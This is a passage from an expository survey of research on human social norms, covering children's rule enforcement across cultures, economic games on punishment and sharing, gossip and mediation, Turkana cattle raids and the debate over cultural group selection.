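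Food taboos like those on Yasawa could have started as a cautious woman's advice, but the experiment made it easy for advice to harden into a rule. Participants gave up nothing by avoiding an imaginary berry and met nobody who had eaten it without harm, whereas a ban on turtle meat would have to overcome people's liking for turtle. Partington and colleagues suggest that disagreement among peers, or a speaker with little authority, might stop advice from becoming a rule.

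### Conventions and sharing in different societies

Almost all early research on how children enforce conventions involved middle-class families in Europe and North America. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies on four continents for *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (2022). Each child watched a video of a man explaining, in the child's own language, how to play a sorting game. Half learned to sort blocks by colour and half by shape. A child then watched a partner who had learned the same rule, and then one who had learned the other rule and so seemed to be playing wrongly.

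Children intervened about 3.5 times as often with the second partner. They intervened more often with this partner in every society, although in Leipzig the difference was small enough to be uncertain. Children intervened most among the Haiǁom of Namibia, who were hunter-gatherers until recently, and least in Leipzig. The researchers had expected city children to correct others most and Haiǁom children to do so least, or perhaps not at all.

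The Haiǁom children used actions and gestures more than words. In all five rural groups, children who spoke were much more likely to say something like "no" or "don't do it" than to refer to a rule, while city children did both about equally often. A study that counted only sentences with words like "should" would have missed most of the correcting in the villages. But "no" is weaker evidence than a reference to a rule that the child has a norm in mind.

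A norm of generosity requires children to give something up, unlike a rule for sorting blocks. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, asked adults and children in eight societies to choose between a generous and a selfish way of dividing rewards. They also showed people one video that called the generous choice right and another that called the selfish choice right, and asked which was more correct. Adults chose generously more often in societies where more people judged the generous video more correct.

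According to ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019), children's choices did not vary between societies until about age eight to ten. Children also became more responsive to the videos in middle childhood, in much the same way everywhere. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* found similar timing in the Republic of the Congo. The researchers had predicted that BaYaka and Bandongo children would learn to share with their own people before learning to share with the other group, but the children learned both, mostly by middle childhood.

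Children thus start correcting puppets about five years before they follow a local norm in their own sharing. Some of this gap may come from the difference between games and sharing, but it also suggests that children understand that a rule exists well before they will give up something of their own to follow it.

### An evolved norm psychology, or ordinary learning

In 2011 Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich proposed that humans have an evolved norm psychology, a set of inherited abilities and motives for working out a community's rules, remembering them, following them and noticing when others break them. They argue that culture changed which genes were favoured, as in the usual account of milk drinking and the lactase gene. Once people learned a great deal from one another, each community came to share standards of behaviour, and those who broke them lost their reputation, their allies or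 their chance to marry. Genes that made people quicker to detect and adopt local rules therefore spread, which made norms more stable.

On this view, children should look for rules without prompting, accept arbitrary ones and defend them against others, and in the experiments they do. The similar timing across societies also fits this view, and House and colleagues interpret their own results this way.

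Alternatively, general learning from approval and disapproval may be enough for children to internalize rules. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval works as a reward and disapproval as a punishment, as food and pain do for many animals. Learning from other people's reactions is also quicker than learning from consequences, since a farmer can frown at an apprentice's mistake months before the crop fails. Learners benefit from heeding these reactions only if the people reacting mean well, which is a fair assumption about parents. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued more broadly that people build many supposedly inborn social abilities from general learning and a few simple biases.

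Children in every society grow up with approval and disapproval, so even if children everywhere enforce rules, that does not show whether the tendency is innate or learned. Nobody rewarded the three-year-olds for defending the snail-shell routine, but their parents had been telling them "don't" and "not like that" for three years. Partington and colleagues cite an analysis of recorded speech to young children in which parents often gave categorical orders when teaching them how to behave. A child could learn from such orders that there is a right way to do most things.

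Chimpanzees pose a problem for the learning account. They also learn from rewards, but in a controlled experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, they punished thieves who took food from them and not those who stole from others. So something besides reward learning must differ between the species. On the learning account, natural selection may have acted on how strongly people respond to approval, so both sides can accept a genetic difference. They disagree about whether it concerns rules in particular. Children who grow up with very little correction would be the most informative to study, since the learning account predicts that they should be slower to infer rules from a single action.

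### Obeying a norm and internalizing it

To internalize a norm is to follow it for its own sake, even when nobody is watching. Obedience is poor evidence of this because, as *The emergence of human prosociality* notes, someone who follows a norm may only want to avoid sanctions, whereas a bystander who defends it with nothing at stake seems to care about the norm itself. That is one reason researchers test whether children protest when a puppet breaks a rule. But an adult is always in the room during these experiments, and the child may be trying to please them.

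A better test removes the outside reasons for complying one at a time and measures how much compliance remains. Researchers can make choices anonymous, tell people that hardly anyone else complies, or require people to give up more to comply. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses a similar test to define social norms. In her account, people follow a social norm only if they believe that others follow it and expect them to follow it too, while they follow a moral norm regardless.

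Until late 2002, New York City could not make United Nations diplomats pay their parking fines, which created a natural test of whether they would obey rules without enforcement. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from Norway, Sweden and Canada had no unpaid tickets, while those from Kuwait averaged about 250 each. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98% after the city gained the power to take away diplomatic number plates. So most offenders had responded only to enforcement, and some diplomats had complied without it. Their compliance doesn't prove that they had internalized the rules, because they may have feared embarrassment at home.

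Deutchman and Yang (2026), in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, asked 535 people to each rate eight behaviours involving one kind of norm, which was convention, fairness, harm, generosity or purity. They considered a norm more internalized if people said they would follow it for its own sake, thought it was important, and would be less influenced by whether others knew what they did or did the same.

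Harm norms generally scored as the most internalized. On a 100-point scale, people's inner motivation to do what such norms require was 9.5 points higher than for conventions and 18 points higher than for fairness. Fairness scored below conventions, although most theories of morality treat it as moral. The pattern was less clear for things people should not do. Participants rated avoiding harmful acts about 11 points more important than avoiding breaches of convention, but their sensitivity to reputation did not differ between the five kinds of norm. The planned measure of reputation was unreliable, and the researchers had to drop half its questions.

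These ratings rely on what people say about themselves, and someone who is fair only for the sake of their reputation has good reason to claim they would be fair anyway.

### Why an inner motive might evolve

An inner motive to follow norms can do a person great harm, so it is not obvious why natural selection would favour one. One possible benefit is that it prevents miscalculation. Suppose a thief gains 10 if the theft goes unnoticed and loses 300 if it is discovered. Stealing then gains 6.9 on average at a 1% risk of discovery, but loses 5.5 at a 5% risk. People who weigh up each case will sometimes underestimate the risk, an error that people who never steal avoid. In 2003 the economist Herbert Gintis argued that if the capacity to internalize norms is beneficial on the whole, people may also absorb norms that make them sacrifice their own interests for the group.

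In 2017 Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson modelled how the capacity could evolve through collective action. People in their simulations live in groups and decide whether to join in a shared task, such as defending the group against predators or competing with another group. They also decide whether to punish those who stay out. Each person gives some weight, η, to the inner value of following the norm, and the rest to material payoff. In simplified form, they choose whatever maximizes

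(1 − η) × material payoff + η × normative value

Suppose that joining leaves a person materially worse off by k, and that following the norm is worth v to them. They join if η is greater than k/(k + v). The table uses v = 4.

| Net material loss from joining (k) | Weight on the norm (η) needed to join |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 36 | 90% |
| 396 | 99% |

Someone with η = 0 ignores the norm, while someone with η = 1 follows it regardless of material losses.

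The weight η starts at zero, is inherited and can mutate. Selection acts on it through material success, because a good conscience does not in itself increase reproduction. Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily, and with much larger effects on behaviour, when groups promoted the punishment of free riders. Promoting participation alone had little effect.

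The table suggests why. If people who stay out are fined 3, the net loss from joining falls from 4 to 1, and people who care only slightly about the norm now join. One person who has internalized the duty to punish can therefore change the behaviour of many others, whereas one who has internalized only the duty to take part adds just one participant.

Most simulated people ended up with intermediate weights, so they followed norms when they did not lose too much by it. Some runs also produced small minorities of people who were immune to norms and people who would make any sacrifice for the group. Real populations seem to include both kinds, but the simulations show only that such a mixture could evolve. Nobody has measured these weights in living people or knows how much our ancestors lost by joining in or by punishing others.

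## Sharing games, punishment and gossip across societies

In their simulations, Gavrilets and Richerson set how much people lost by joining a shared task or by punishing those who stayed out. Experimenters can set similar losses for living people by having them play games for real money. To study shared tasks, they most often use the public goods game.

### One round of the game

In the usual version of the public goods game, four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens, which are worth money. Each player decides how many to put into a group project and keeps the rest. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who put in nothing. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6 tokens, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

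If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends up with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the project pays 24 to each of the four. The contributors then have 24, while the fourth player, whom economists call a free rider, has 44.

Contributions usually fall when the game is repeated. The economist Simon Gächter attributes much of people's willingness to cooperate to "conditional cooperators", who cooperate if others do. They tend to contribute less when they see someone free riding.

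In 2002 Gächter and Ernst Fehr published an experiment in which players could see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. The free rider above gained 12 tokens by holding back (44 instead of 32), so the other players could wipe out the gain by spending four tokens between them. Fehr and Gächter changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same player twice, which meant that a punisher could not profit from an offender's better behaviour later. Players punished free riders anyway, and cooperation flourished when punishment was allowed but broke down when it was ruled out. Fehr and Gächter concluded that players punished out of anger at free riders.

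### The same game in 16 cities

Most early experiments of this kind took place in western Europe and the United States. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Each group of four stayed together for ten rounds. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
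|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, although the evidence was weak in some of these, and made no significant difference in the other five. Students in every city punished free riders to a fairly similar degree. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, while in some cities students punished generous players as harshly as free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

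Revenge probably explains some antisocial punishment. Players who lost tokens to punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They never learned who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious people to suspect. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players resented people who made them look stingy, or distrusted generosity from strangers.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. It also varied with several other national characteristics, and 16 countries are too few to separate them. Antisocial punishment does not explain the whole difference in cooperation. Students in cities where it was common contributed less even in the first round, before anyone had punished anyone, so they may have arrived expecting less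 of one another.

### Sharing in small-scale societies

University students are an unrepresentative sample of humanity. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) ran sharing games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya and the villagers of Yasawa. The stake in each game was a day's local wage.

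In the ultimatum game, one player offers part of a sum of money to another, who can accept or reject the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but overall, 56.5% of people said they would reject an offer of 10%. At that rate, a player who offers 10% earns on average 0.435 × 90 = 39% of the stake, less than the 50% they would keep after an even split that everyone accepts.

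Rejection rates for low offers varied widely between societies. Fewer than 15% of people rejected them in five societies, including Yasawa, where nearly all women keep the fish taboos of pregnancy. In four other populations, more than 60% did. In eight populations, people rejected low offers so seldom that 10% was the most profitable offer, while in two the most profitable offer was 50%. In six populations, people also became more likely to reject an offer as it rose above half. This does not look like a mistake, because it appeared in so many places.

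A second game tested whether people would punish on behalf of someone else. Suppose the first player has $100 to divide and gives the second $10. A third player, who has $50, may pay $10 to take $30 from the first. About two-thirds of people would pay when the first player gave nothing. The share was about 28% among the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia, but over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

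In a third game, one player divided the money and nobody could respond. People gave more in populations where third parties were more willing to punish. Henrich and colleagues interpret this as a sign that punishment and generosity evolved together, though a correlation across 14 populations (excluding students) can't show which came first. Age, sex, education, income and wealth explained little of the difference between populations.

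### The second-order free-rider problem

Punishing free riders helps everyone who contributes, but only the punishers give up anything to do it. Contributors can therefore free ride on other people's punishing, which theorists call the second-order free-rider problem. Suppose that, in the round described earlier, two of the three contributors each spend 2 tokens on punishing the free rider and the third spends nothing. The free rider drops to 32 tokens, the two punishers have 22 each and the third contributor has 24. If people copy the highest earners, or if selection favours them, punishers should become rarer until nobody is left to deter free riders.

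Boyd and Richerson published one solution in 1992. Imagine a group of n people who all follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. Following the rule costs each person c, and each punisher takes d from an offender. In simplified form, breaking the rule doesn't pay as long as

c < (n − 1) × d

In a group of 50 where each punisher takes 1 from an offender's payoff (d = 1), people will follow any rule that lowers their own payoff by less than 49. They will also punish offenders, because failing to punish brings the same penalty. Punishers lose little, since hardly anyone breaks the rule.

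The formula does not include the rule's benefit to the group, so the rule could require people to share meat, scar their children or shun widows. Boyd and Richerson made this point in their title, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". Punishment is therefore a poor explanation of why human groups cooperate in particular, but a good one of why they keep such different customs.

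The model also doesn't explain how punishment gets started. In a group of 50 where everyone breaks the rule, a lone punisher would lose payoff each time they punished one of the 49 others, and each punishment would reduce an offender's payoff by only 1. One proposal is that groups with many punishers outcompete groups with few. Another is that punishers gain something personally, such as a reputation for being trustworthy.

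Many models of punishment also assume that only free riders get punished. The results from the 16 cities suggest dropping this assumption, as Rand and Nowak did in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*. When players in their model could punish cooperators too, punishment no longer increased cooperation.

### Punishment over generations in the laboratory

Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested whether a habit of punishing could build up as people passed on advice. They treated successive groups of ten Californian students as generations. In each of ten rounds, students could put up to 50 cents into a fund, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Students could also punish, and each punisher took 10 cents from everyone who had given too little.

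If nine students contributed fully and one gave nothing, the free rider earned 90 cents and the others earned 40 cents each. If four players punished the free rider, that student's earnings fell to 50 cents, the amount everyone earns when all contribute. In one experiment, each group left written advice for the next, and in the other, some players came back to play with newcomers.

| Cost of punishing, per round | Average number of punishers (of 10) in the last three generations |
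|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| 1 cent | 4.2 |
| 2 cents | 1.0 |
| 5 cents | 2.6 |

Punishing clearly evolved only when it cost 1 cent. In all four series of groups at that price, it first fell to a low level, then rose over later generations to about the amount that made free riding pointless. Baum and Richerson suggest that the groups may first have had to learn why punishment was needed. When punishing was free, students sometimes punished so much that they earned less than groups that had to pay for it. Newcomers listened to experienced players only when some of those players agreed. One returning player who urged punishment had no effect, but when two did so, the rate of punishing among newcomers rose from 14% to 38%.

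There were only a few series at each price of punishment, and all the players came from one university, where even groups without advice contributed generously. Still, the results fit the theory in one respect, since punishment lasted when it cost the punisher a tenth of what it cost the offender but did not clearly take hold when it cost a fifth or a half.

### What people do about everyday offences

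Outside the laboratory, punishers aren't anonymous, and an offender may retaliate. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, asked 257 Dutch adults to report behaviour they considered immoral or improper every day for two weeks. Participants also reported how they had responded to 1,236 incidents, and could list more than one response for each.

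Participants had gossiped about the offender in 44.1% of cases, confronted them in 35.4% and avoided them in 34.8%. When participants had been present, confrontation was about as common as gossip. People confronted offenders more often when they were the victims, had more power than the offender, or valued the offender. They turned to gossip and avoidance when the offence was worse or the offender more powerful. Bystanders wanted to punish offenders about as much as victims did, but victims were much more likely to do so. Confrontation was much rarer when a stranger had wronged another stranger, the situation that third-party punishment games simulate.

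Gossip can make a norm easier to enforce because people can punish an offender by withholding help. Suppose neighbours do each other favours that take 1 unit from the giver and provide 3 to the receiver. A neighbour who hears that someone cheats and refuses him a favour deprives him of 3, as a punisher does in the public goods game. But the punisher gives up 1 to do this, while the neighbour keeps 1. Passing on the gossip takes only a conversation, usually out of the offender's hearing, so the second-order free-rider problem nearly disappears.

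Gossip and refused favours don't always work as punishment. Refusing a favour looks mean unless other people know the reason, so the gossip has to travel at least as far as news of the refusal. A rival can also spread a false story. An offender who doesn't depend on the neighbours, such as a rich landowner or a traveller, loses little when they refuse to help. Molho and colleagues add that gossip may be slow to stop an offence that is still going on.

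Societies differ in which responses to norm violations they consider proper, and people seem able to learn this by watching others. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to scenes such as a parent swearing at a daycare centre. At first, participants chose to do nothing 73% of the time. They then guessed how other people had reacted to a different set of scenes and saw the real answers, which the researchers had selected so that one group saw mostly gossip, another mostly avoidance and the third mostly confrontation.

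When participants judged the original scenes again, the estimated probability of choosing gossip had risen from 2.6% to 6.0% among those who had watched others gossip, but by only about one percentage point in the other two groups. The effects for avoidance and confrontation were smaller and less clear. Overall, participants did not rate the offences as worse than before, so they had learned something about how to respond without disapproving more strongly, at least over the few minutes of an online survey. Nearly all participants were women, and none faced a real offender.

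### Payment and mediation

Ethnographers have recorded how people in hundreds of societies deal with offenders, but researchers disagree about how often people outside a dispute punish offenders. Singh and Garfield (2022) studied Mentawai farmers in Indonesia in *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice*. In his account of the fieldwork, *How justice works in a small-scale society*, Singh describes conducting 199 interviews and collecting 444 cases of wrongdoing, such as theft and adultery, in a year.

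The usual response to an offence was a payment called *tulou*, which replaced what the victim lost and added a penalty. According to *How do third parties help maintain cooperation?* (2023), a summary from IAST, where Garfield worked, the offender's clan pays the victim's clan. Nearly 20% of offences led to no payment, and payment was less likely between relatives. Third parties never punished offenders.

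Third parties made up about 75% of the mediators people called in from outside the government, and many of them were shamans or elders. Singh and Garfield conclude that Mentawai penalties serve mainly to restore cooperation between the two sides. They also found little evidence of indirect sanctions by third parties, so gossip does not seem to have taken the place of direct punishment, although gossip is easier to forget or conceal than a payment of pigs or land.

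*Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, by Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, seems to contradict this, even though Zachary Garfield worked on both studies. Coders read 3,961 ethnographic passages about 60 mostly nonindustrial societies and found third-party punishment in about 94% of the societies and victims punishing offenders in about 67%.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The 2022 study counted what happened in several hundred disputes, while the later one counted a society as having third-party punishment if at least two passages described it, so a society where it was rare would still qualify. For example, in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, Fitouchi and Singh found third parties punishing in 6.6% of offences among the Kiowa of North America. The later study also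 defines punishment broadly, including fines imposed by courts, execution, and the ridicule that whole camps of Mbuti foragers in the Congo Basin direct at offenders. Garfield and colleagues acknowledge that ethnographers are more likely to notice a public punishment than a private quarrel, and the coders read only passages that an archive had indexed under subjects such as sanctions and justice.

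The survey's evidence on how punishment varies is more reliable. People punished on behalf of relatives somewhat more often where clans and other family institutions were strong. Punishment on behalf of the wider community was associated with specialised occupations and political organisation. An earlier survey, *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023), found that societies with stored food and intensive economies tend to use material penalties, while egalitarian ones rely more on damage to reputation.

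People in other societies may also care about repairing the harm. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (May 2026) reports four experiments with 74 Mentawai and 600 American adults. In both countries, the wish to see an offender punished reflected a concern both to deter further offences and to make up for the victim's loss. Punishment in the public goods game cannot compensate the victim, because each token spent on it destroys four and the victim receives none of them.

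## Turkana cattle raids and competition between groups

The Turkana herd cattle, camels, sheep and goats in the dry north-west of Kenya. They sometimes raid neighbouring peoples for livestock. If a man hangs back in the fighting, other men of his age may later beat him, although no chief or court orders it. This is an example of punishment outside the laboratory, in fights where people die, and it has become important evidence for the claim that competition between groups has shaped human norms.

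### Raiding without a state

*Combat stress in a small-scale society suggests divergent evolutionary roots* (Zefferman and Mathew, 2021) describes two kinds of Turkana raid. In a stealth raid, fewer than a dozen men try to take animals unnoticed. In a battle raid, hundreds attack openly. Anyone may propose a raid, and if the idea catches on, messengers carry it to other settlements. Men usually go with their age mates, a close group born within a few years of one another. Friends may press a man to join, but nobody has the authority to make him. The party walks 50 to 100 kilometres, surrounds a settlement on three sides, and leaves the side towards home open so that it can drive the animals out. The survivors divide the cattle, sometimes with threats or violence.

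The anthropologist Sarah Mathew estimates that a warrior has about a 1% risk of dying in each raid. At that rate, a man who goes on 20 raids has an 18% chance of being killed. Near the border with South Sudan, raiding accounts for about half of all deaths among adult men, and nearly half of those deaths occur while the men are defending their own herds.

A warrior who hides at the rear lowers his own risk and may still share in the cattle if the others win, like a free rider in a public goods game. To find out what happens to such men, Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in pre-state warfare*, reconstructed 88 recent raids from interviews during nine and a half months of fieldwork. They recruited herders visiting a market town because the surrounding camps were too dangerous to work in. According to a news report on the research, *Study of East African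 group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011), the 118 men interviewed said someone had deserted before the fighting in 43% of raids and someone had fought badly enough to deserve punishment in 45%.

After a raid, the warriors discuss who fought well and who did not. The community criticises the cowards, and their age mates decide together what to do about them. They may tie a man to a tree and beat him, or make him give up a prized bull.

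The interviews show that punishment happens, but not that the raids would collapse without it. The Nyangatom, a related people on the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan, also send hundreds of men on battle raids. In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, Glowacki and Wrangham found no explicit sanctions there for desertion or cowardice, but they did find a reward. Elders remembered as keen raiders in their youth had more wives and children than other elders. Younger raiders had no such advantage, probably because they give captured animals to older relatives and can claim livestock in return only years later, when they want to marry. The sample included just 29 elders and left out men who had been killed on raids.

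Why anyone among the Turkana takes the trouble to punish is also unclear. In *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, Mathew (2017) told people stories about a warrior who sees another man's cowardice. Listeners disapproved of the warrior much more if he did nothing than if he punished the coward appropriately. They disapproved even more if he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man, and they thought it wrong to punish without consulting others. These rules leave less room for the antisocial punishment that students inflicted on one another in some cities.

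But Mathew heard of no real case in which anyone had punished a man for failing to punish. The Turkana therefore don't exactly fit Boyd and Richerson's model, in which failing to punish brings the same penalty as breaking the rule. Milder consequences may be enough to make men punish, since joining in a collective beating takes far less courage than standing one's ground in a raid.

### How a norm could spread with its group

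Turkana norms strongly condemn raiding other Turkana, a population of up to a million, most of whom a given herder will never meet. The same norms approve of raiding the neighbours. Punishment can make people obey such a rule, but it could equally enforce a rule that protected only a man's own clan. Cultural group selection is one explanation of why some enforceable rules become common and others don't. It is the spread of norms because groups that hold them survive, grow or are imitated more than other groups. The argument has four steps:

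1. Groups differ in their norms.
2. The differences last, even though people move between groups.
3. Some of the differences affect how well groups do.
4. The norms of successful groups spread through conquest, migration or imitation.

*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) gives the example of two populations with different rules about stealing livestock. One forbids its members to steal from anyone who follows the same rule, while the other forbids them to steal only from relatives. The second population loses more to internal theft, so it may grow more slowly, lose people to the first population, or decide to copy it. No member can fix the problem alone, because someone who stops stealing while the neighbours continue only becomes poorer.

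Conquest can spread norms even when most of the defeated survive. In the nineteenth century the Nuer, in what is now South Sudan, took over much of the land of the neighbouring Dinka and absorbed many Dinka, whose descendants grew up as Nuer. The Turkana have also gained land. *Ethnic conflicts in North-West Kenya* describes how Turkana raids from 1974 onwards drove the Pokot out of up to a third of their territory. But the raiders were well armed, and guns may explain their success better than norms do.

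### Measuring differences between groups

Culture and genes differ at the second step. Biologists have long doubted that competition between groups has much effect on genes, because a few migrants in each generation soon make neighbouring groups genetically alike. Migrants can't change their genes, but they can adopt local customs, and they have good reason to if the majority punishes anyone who doesn't.

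The standard measure of such differences is F_ST, the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups rather than within them. For a norm that people either hold or don't,

F_ST = (variance of the norm's frequency between groups) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

where p̄ is the norm's average frequency. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large, hold the norm. The average is 0.5 and each group lies 0.3 away from it, so the variance between groups is 0.3² = 0.09. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 gives an F_ST of 0.36. An F_ST of 0 would mean that the groups were identical, and 1 that everyone in one group held the norm and nobody in the other did.

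The table shows what happens to these two groups when 5% of each moves to the other every generation. In the middle column, newcomers keep their norm and pass it on as they would a gene. In the last column, learners also conform to the majority, following the earlier formula for conformist transmission with D = 0.3.

| Generation | F_ST with migration only | F_ST with migration and conformity |
|---|---|---|
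| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.33 |

If more than about 6.5% of each group moved in every generation, migration would overcome conformity of this strength and the two groups would converge. Punishing newcomers who keep their old ways would raise that limit.

F_ST also indicates how large a benefit must be before competition between groups can favour self-sacrifice. Suppose that each altruist gives up c, and that a group made up entirely of altruists gains b per member. Within a group, altruists do worse than their neighbours by c. Between groups, a group of altruists does better than a group without any by b − c. Weighting each effect by its share of the variation, altruism spreads if

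F_ST × (b − c) > (1 − F_ST) × c

which simplifies to F_ST × b > c. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* uses a model of this kind, in which F_ST has a central role, but argues that cultural distance can also hold back outcomes that would be good for the group. Sharp differences can, for instance, stop a group from borrowing a neighbour's better norm, because conformists won't adopt a practice that few people around them follow.

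In 2009, Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath used answers to the World Values Survey, a large international poll, to estimate an average cultural F_ST of about 0.08 between neighbouring countries. The genetic figure was about 0.005. By the formula above, the benefit of altruism would have to be more than 12.5 times its cost if people inherited it culturally, but more than 200 times if they inherited it genetically. Modern countries have schools, borders and national media that keep their people distinct, so they are poor stand-ins for the groups of the distant past. Handley and Mathew's cultural F_ST figures for herding peoples in northern Kenya are a better guide. Those between different peoples are at least as high, at 0.087 to 0.215, while those between clans or territorial sections of the same people are only 0.002 to 0.058.

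The thresholds apply to behaviour that leaves a person worse off than their neighbours. When punishment makes obeying a norm worthwhile, selection within the group no longer works against it. Competition between groups then only has to favour some already stable customs over others, which theorists call equilibrium selection. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) describes the theory this way.

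### How fast groups disappear

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated the speed of this process from ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea. About 2% to 31% of local groups disappeared each generation, depending on the region. Many of the defeated survived and scattered to live with other groups.

If 15% of groups without a useful norm disappear in each generation, compared with 5% of groups with it, and offshoots of the survivors replace them, the odds that a group has the norm grow by a factor of 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, per generation. The norm then needs about 40 generations, or a thousand years, to spread from 10% of groups to 90%. Soltis and his colleagues likewise concluded that a single beneficial trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. This process is fast enough to matter in the history of farming societies but far too slow to explain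 a norm that spreads within a lifetime. Norms can spread faster when groups imitate successful ones, because no group has to die out first.

### Whom Kenyan herders would help

If competition between groups shaped norms of cooperation, people should cooperate most readily with those who share their culture. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction in northern Kenya. They asked 759 Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana whether they agreed with 49 statements about proper conduct, and calculated F_ST from the answers. Participants also judged 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. Depending on the version, the stranger belonged to the participant's own clan, another clan or another people.

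Participants were less likely to say that cooperating was right if the stranger came from a more culturally distant group, as measured by cultural F_ST. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted probability of this judgment. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, which fits the idea that warfare drives selection between groups.

There were exceptions. The Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak and need the Samburu as allies, so strategy seems to have mattered more than culture in this case. The Borana were the most generous to outsiders. Handley and Mathew link this to the influence of Islam and suggest that religions may also compete as groups.

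The study is a real but limited test. The stories measured what people call right, not what they do. Cultural distance was also highly correlated with physical distance in this region (0.93), so differences may build up gradually across the landscape without marking off separate groups that could compete. Physical distance had no significant effect of its own, but the effects of two such closely related variables are hard to separate statistically. Differences in raiding norms are better evidence because their correlation with distance was lower (0.63). The largest differences in F_ST were between peoples, so any theory that predicts favouritism towards one's own people would fit much of the result.

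### The case against

*Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016) set out the evidence for the theory, and the journal printed 27 commentaries alongside it. In *The burden of proof for a cultural group selection account*, Barclay and Krupp (2016) accepted that the process is plausible but said the article had not shown it to be the cause of human cooperation. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) complained that the title called the role of cultural group selection "essential", while the article ended by arguing only that the idea should be taken seriously. They added that large societies are too recent to have shaped evolved human nature.

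The reply, *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, restated the argument that selection between groups will happen if groups vary, the variation is heritable and it affects which groups succeed. That is correct, but it doesn't show how much of human cooperation arose this way. Boyd and Richerson have since gathered evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers also cooperated in large numbers, in communal hunts, warfare and the building of shared facilities. This weakens the objection that large-scale cooperation is recent, but it doesn't establish what produced it.

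The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more basic objection in a 2012 essay, "The False Allure of Group Selection". He argued that groups don't copy themselves as organisms do, and that people design many of their institutions on purpose. Rulers coerce or reward their followers, and individuals respond to the incentives. In Pinker's view, once a historian has described these choices, calling the result group selection adds nothing. The biologist David Queller replied that the group and individual approaches are "two different languages describing the same world", though he prefers the individual one. His reply is quoted in a 2018 blog post, *The debate about cultural selection*.

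Queller's answer defends the mathematics, but if the group and individual descriptions are equivalent, it doesn't settle whether the group description is useful. The Turkana case is a better test. Individual choice explains why a warrior who expects a beating for fleeing stands and fights, but it has more trouble explaining why the rules stop at the edge of the group. Handley and Mathew point out that herders know how many men die in raids, that elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, and that all the peoples would gain from a ban on raiding one another. If people adopted the rules that suited them, such bans should be common.

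Nyangatom elders receive much of the livestock that younger men risk their lives to capture, so the elders, who have the most influence, may want the raids to continue. The Turkana divide captured cattle differently, and nobody has measured who benefits most from raiding among them.

Another rival theory is partner choice, in which people prefer to marry, herd and trade with those who treat others well, so a good reputation is worth the effort of earning it. When asked about Mathew's stories, people could also say whether they would refuse a man help or marriage, which is how partner choice would work. Punishing on behalf of others may also benefit the punisher. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* proposes that people evolved to treat the mistreatment of someone else as a sign that they may be next, and punish to deter it. Turkana age mates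 have a more obvious interest in punishing a coward, since he puts the men beside him in danger.

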